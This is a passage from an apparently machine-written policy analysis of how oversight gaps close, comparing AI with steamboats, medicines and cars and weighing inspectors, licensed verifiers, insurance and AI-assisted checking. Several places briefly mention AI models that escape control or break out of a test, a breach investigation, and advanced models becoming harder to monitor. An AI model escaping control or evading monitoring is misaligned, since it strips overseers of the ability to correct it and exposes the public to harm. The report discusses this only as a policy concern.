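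In the newer cases, most of the delay came before the first law. For cars, the first law took 58 years and standards took two more. In the two oldest cases, the first law failed, and working oversight took another 15 years for steamboats and 32 for medicines. A first law is therefore weak evidence that a gap is about to close, unless it comes with people who can enforce it.

The lag for AI in Europe, 3 years 8 months, is shorter than any in the table. The comparison is much less favorable to AI when measured by how far the technology had spread. When the first car standards took effect in 1968, the US had about one vehicle for every two people. Generative AI had reached more than 60% of American adults before Europe's powers over models took effect, and the US still has no equivalent powers.

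### What was present where the gaps closed

Five conditions recur in the histories: visible harm, something officials could count, insurers with a reason to prevent losses, a funded inspectorate with powers, and shared data on what had gone wrong. The table includes periods when oversight was failing, to show which conditions are not enough by themselves.

| Case and period | Visible harm | Countable object | Insurers who inspect | Funded inspectorate with powers | Shared incident data |
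|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 to 1852 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mainly press reports |
| Steamboats, after 1852 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factory boilers, 1866 to 1905 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, through insurers |
| Medicines, 1906 to 1938 | Often hidden | Yes | No | Staff, but weak powers | No |
| Medicines, after 1962 | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cars, before 1966 | Yes, but scattered | Yes | Seldom | No | Deaths, but few causes |
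| Airlines, after 1976 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Derivatives, 2000 to 2008 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Social media, before 2016 | Disputed | Partly | No | Weak | No |

Seven technologies are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Comparing a single technology before and after a change is more informative.

**Visible harm** often got a law passed, but not necessarily a good one. The Moselle disaster led to the useless law of 1838. The number of people who died at once also mattered more than the total. Boilers had killed factory workers for decades before 58 deaths in one building moved Massachusetts to act, while tens of thousands of separate road deaths a year produced no federal law on car design. Disasters achieved most when someone had already drafted a good bill, as in 1938 and 1962, although Congress ignored a good draft in 1838.

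Inspectors could better judge their workload when they could count what they had to inspect. Boilers and aircraft have owners, locations and serial numbers, so officials could list them and see which ones they had not checked. Nobody had such a list for private derivatives before 2012. But counting is at best a first step, since Americans registered their cars from the early days of motoring and still waited until the 1960s for safety standards.

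**Insurers** provided some of the missing oversight of factory boilers because inspections cost them less than explosions and inspectors could see the defects. Mashaw reports that steamboat insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842, which removed their reason to prevent explosions. Car insurers could raise premiums without examining how manufacturers designed cars. The clearest warning is AIG, an insurance group that took on an enormous risk it had badly misjudged. Insurance helps only where the insurer stays in the market, can inspect what it covers and would lose its own money.

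Government had **a funded inspectorate** in every case where it closed the gap. This is partly true by definition, because oversight only counts as working if somebody enforces the law. The steamboat laws are better evidence because the boats and the danger were the same in 1851 and 1853, but by 1853 inspectors had salaries, tests and the power to withdraw licences, and explosions fell well below the earlier trend. Staff without powers did much less, as at the FDA in 1937. A regulator with both staff and powers can still fail if it delegates the wrong decisions, as the 737 MAX shows.

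**Shared incident data** worked when it explained causes. The US had road death figures going back to 1900, but an engineer couldn't learn from a national total which steering column was dangerous. The warning about the approach to Washington could have saved 92 people because it described a specific mistake that other pilots were likely to repeat.

### Which of these conditions AI has

The harm AI causes is visible only in some uses. The Hugging Face breach made news around the world, but unfair rejections by hiring tools mostly stay hidden. In this respect, AI models that escape control resemble exploding boilers, and hiring tools are closer to worthless medicines.

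It is easy to count the companies that build the leading models, but hard to count the ways those models are used. A model can also change within weeks, while a boiler stayed much the same between tests. Uses such as hiring and credit scoring are therefore further from meeting this condition than model development is.

Insurers have so far done little to help with oversight of AI. Since January 2026, American liability insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to their policies. If many insurers use it, AI will be in the same position as steamboats in 1842.

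Europe has started to build an AI inspectorate, with enforcement powers and 72 staff to use them. The American testing centre can only advise, so it is more like the Franklin Institute than the steamboat inspection service of 1852.

In 1974, United's warning could have given TWA's pilots a specific account of someone else's near miss in time to avoid repeating it. The confidential reports and public databases contain incident data, but neither gives a company that kind of warning.

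## Choosing ways to close the gap

An authority can narrow an oversight gap by spending more time on checks, by making each check quicker, or by reducing the AI use that needs a check. In year 3, the hypothetical inspectorate for hiring tools worked 8,000 hours at 20 hours per tool, enough to check 400 of the country's 1,000 tools.

| Change | Tools due a check | Hours per check | Hours worked | Tools checked | Due but unchecked |
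|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 8,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Double the hours worked | 1,000 | 20 | 16,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Halve the hours per check | 1,000 | 10 | 8,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Check only the riskier half | 500 | 20 | 8,000 | 400 | 100 |

Checking only the riskier half seems to work best, but the inspectorate still checks just 400 tools, and 500 others are no longer due a check. If those 500 are nearly as risky as the rest, the measured gap has shrunk but oversight has hardly improved.

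### More public staff

Hiring inspectors raises capacity, but slowly. In 2019 the FDA told congressional auditors that new drug inspectors might need two to three years before they were experienced enough to inspect foreign factories.

Capacity can even fall at first. Suppose an authority with 20 inspectors gets money for ten more. Recruitment takes nine months and training takes a year, during which each trainee uses a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. The authority has the equivalent of 17.5 working inspectors during the training year and 30 afterwards. It makes up the lost work three months after training ends, which is two years after it got the money.

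Agencies that are free to pay more can recruit faster and attract people who need less training. The best evidence is Britain's AISI, which pays above ordinary civil service rates and has found flaws that leading developers acknowledged. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) points out that US federal agencies instead cut their expert staff just as their use of AI was growing.

If the posts are filled after two years but the number of completed reviews has not risen, the money has not increased oversight. The new staff may be doing other work, or experienced inspectors may be leaving as fast as new ones arrive.

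### Licensed private verifiers

Private firms could supply some of the missing capacity. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system in which governments license private regulators and AI companies have to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate. It would work in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but not the method of achieving it.
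2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company covered by the law hires a licensed regulator and has to meet its requirements.
4. Regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and companies can switch between them.
5. The government measures the results among each regulator's clients and can suspend or revoke its licence.

The main example is testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model does not give such help. The group would re-examine the companies' methods often at first and add specific measurements as the science improved.

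Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment in better testing tools, which would make checks cheaper as well as more numerous. They doubt that government engineers would have the incentives to invent such tools. AISI's record of finding flaws partly addresses that doubt, although finding flaws differs from building tools that thousands of companies can use.

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which might be too few customers to support several competing private regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models these markets mathematically, also raises the question of whether AI companies might buy the start-ups that regulate them. The system suits hiring tools or self-driving cars better, because many companies make or use them.

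### What the states have passed

No American state has adopted the whole model. California has gone furthest with SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state has until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which will propose their own measurements and methods. The law leaves out the model's government-set outcomes and its requirement that companies hire a verifier.

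Earlier versions of the law were stronger. An analysis by the California Legislature describes one that would have created a state commission and had verifiers certify AI models. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill stalled in 2025 and that its backers planned to revise the legal protection it offered to certified companies. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not decide the case. This gives companies less reason to volunteer for audits, but it also prevents them from buying immunity from a lenient verifier.

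A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, unregistered auditors may not audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

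Other states are further behind:

- Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations, which Fathom (2026), a group that promotes the idea, says passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other.
- In Ohio, a bill would license verifiers, according to Joseph (2026), in *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026*.
- New York's Senate passed a bill that would make independent audits of high-risk systems compulsory and sent it to the Assembly in June, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports.

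### Can an auditor be honest about a paying client?

The obvious objection to private verifiers is that companies will choose lenient ones. Hadfield and Clark reply that government regulators can be captured too, and that the government can more easily oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. Rivals would also have a reason to expose a competitor that cheats. Hadfield and Clark accept that the system fails if the government does not oversee the private regulators, and cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX as examples of such failures.

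The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire and pay certified auditors. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. Yet 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, and many auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

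The researchers randomly assigned half the plants to a new system with four changes:

- The plant was given an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers rechecked a random sample of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

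Gujarat's experience supports Hadfield and Clark's view that the government must recheck results, but it casts some doubt on their reliance on competition. In the reformed system, plants could not choose their auditor, whereas companies in a regulatory market can choose and switch. California's law forbids paying a verifier according to its findings, but still lets the company choose and pay the verifier, much as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

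Rechecking is also harder for AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney, but as Cotra argues, there is no settled way to measure some of the most serious AI risks. Random rechecks would work best for systems such as hiring tools, where a second auditor can recalculate the selection rates. A scheme is failing if companies move to the verifier that passes everyone, or if no verifier ever loses its licence.

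### Insurance and liability

An insurer can give a company a financial reason to test its AI by lowering the premium if testing reduces the risk. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of an AI failure that would cost $1 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. If testing halves the chance, the insurer can cut the premium by about $10,000, which more than covers a $6,000 test. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes this combination of pricing, measuring and reducing risk as a way for markets to govern AI. Insurers also add oversight capacity by employing inspectors, as boiler insurers did, and they can change premiums at each yearly renewal.

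Insurers need a record of past losses to set prices, and for AI that record mostly doesn't exist. Also, while boilers usually explode one at a time, a fault in one widely used AI model could lead thousands of customers to file claims at once.

Some insurers have tried covering losses from AI. In 2025, for example, the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses caused by AI that performs worse than expected. An insurer can sell such a policy only if somebody first measures how well the AI works.

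But many others have moved to exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
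- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- A third removes bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work.

A lawyer told Jergler in August that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. A month later, Rosanes (2026) reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that the exclusion had reached thousands of general liability policies. Those are still a small share in a country with millions of businesses. Rosanes (2026) also reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

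Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Kenneally's company and Marsh would both gain from a larger market for AI cover, but the standard exclusions show that the problem is real.

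An insurance exclusion could in theory make a company more careful, since the company would have to pay for any harm out of its own money. That works only if the company knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose. Either way, no insurer will inspect a risk it does not cover.

For companion chatbots, liability worked faster than new rules, but it does little about harms that stay hidden, such as unfair rejections by hiring tools. Insurance is failing as a form of oversight if more and more policies exclude AI, or if companies that test their AI pay the same premiums as companies that don't.

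### Using AI to check AI

AI can make checks cheaper, and a firm can start using it within months. The longest record of measured gains is in legal document review. In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack compared people who read every document with teams that used software to find the relevant ones. The software-assisted teams read only about 2% of the documents and found about 77% of the relevant ones, while the manual reviewers found 59%. Cormack's university had fielded one of the software-assisted teams.

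OpenAI researchers found something similar for computer code in 2024. A model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

The hypothetical insurer's staff can carefully read only 600 of its 1,800 weekly letters, and they catch 80% of the errors in those. If an AI system chose 600 letters that contained 80 of the 90 errors, staff would catch 64 and the other 26 would reach customers. If staff instead read every letter quickly, 45 errors would reach customers.

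The AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI writer, especially if both use the same model. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the letters that the checker passed. If they find more errors there than expected, or if planted errors get through, the saving is not real.

Checking with AI can be expensive and may not be independent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of AI credits. That is more than the $350,000 that IFP allowed for one technical employee for a year. OpenAI donated the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A public fund for computing costs would at least remove the need for donated credits.

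For government decisions, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and that the law define which model changes require a new review. Courts and officials could then reuse one evaluation across many decisions. This would help with backlogs caused by frequent updates, but the proposal has no measured results.

AI oversight of the most capable systems may also become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

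### Narrowing or slowing use

The demand for oversight falls if fewer risky systems are in use, or if they spread more slowly. A hospital or ministry can immediately refuse to deploy a system it cannot check, while a legal restriction can take years to pass.

Risk tiers concentrate checks where mistakes matter most, but someone has to define the tiers. When Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2024, he objected that it judged models by size without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. His argument is sound for hiring or medicine, but it works less well for a model that breaks out of a test, because that model can do harm before anyone puts it to use.

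Approval before deployment requires a company to pass a test before it releases an AI system. China's standard for public generative AI services is unusually precise. Hadfield and Clark report that it requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. Some of the questions enforce censorship, and the standard's effects on the quality and cost of Chinese AI are unknown.

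Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach before somebody notices it. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months while researchers looked for misuse.

The number of uses in each stage determines how rare a failure it can detect. If a system has no serious failures in n uses, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A trial of 1,000 uses without a serious failure puts this upper limit at about 0.3%. At a rate just below that, a million uses would still produce almost 3,000 failures. A trial of 100,000 uses without a serious failure would lower the limit to about 30 failures per million. The calculation assumes that people in the trial use the system as later users will, and that somebody notices every failure.

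Restrictions are failing if the approving body never refuses anything, if operators relabel risky systems as safe ones, or if employees move to unapproved tools on their own phones.

### The case against early rules

The strongest argument against acting early is that lawmakers will write mistakes into rules that are slow to correct. Caputo gives the example of a US air pollution standard, where changing one number took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments. An AI rule based on a poor measure of risk could stay in force through many generations of models.

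People also die when a useful technology is delayed. In 1973 Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half. That probably overstates the law's effect, since fewer new drugs were appearing in Britain too. Even so, patients waiting for a good drug are easy to overlook.

A review is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose an AI system for hospitals would save 100 lives a year, so that delaying it six months for review would lead to 50 deaths. Suppose also that the system might have a hidden defect that would kill 400 people before anyone noticed. A review that reliably found the defect would be worthwhile if the chance of such a defect were above 12.5% (50/400). The same review would almost never be worthwhile for a system that sorts invoices.

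Supporters of early rules reply that waiting makes control harder, as Collingridge argued. The 1976 US chemicals law, for example, was less strict about products already on sale. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to face powerful lobbying against AI regulation and arguments that they need to stay competitive. Europe has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI under similar pressure.

The argument for waiting is convincing for detailed technical requirements, which are likely to be wrong and hard to change. It is much weaker for duties to register a system, keep records and report failures, because these produce the knowledge needed to write later rules. Requiring approval before use is easiest to justify where the harm would be sudden or irreversible. Even then, the law should set a date for reviewing the approval test.

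### Matching the remedy to the gap

Some remedies depend on others. A licensing scheme needs public staff who can recheck the verifiers' work, and no remedy can address a use of AI that nobody outside the organisation knows about.

| Problem | Try first | Likely wait | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside knows about the use | A duty to register and disclose it | Months to years | Audits keep finding unlisted systems |
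| Inspectors have time they don't use | Better management | Months | Completed reviews stay below capacity |
| Inspectors have powers but too few hours | More staff and flexible pay | About two years | Posts fill up but reviews do not increase |
| There are too many companies to inspect | Licensed verifiers, with random rechecks | Two years or more | Companies flock to the most lenient verifier |
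| Losses are visible and common enough to price | Insurance that requires testing | The next renewal, if cover exists | Exclusions spread |
| AI produces more output than people can read | AI screening, with human samples | Months | Planted errors get through |
| Harm could be sudden or irreversible | Staged release or prior approval | Immediate for a deployer, years for a law | No system is ever refused |
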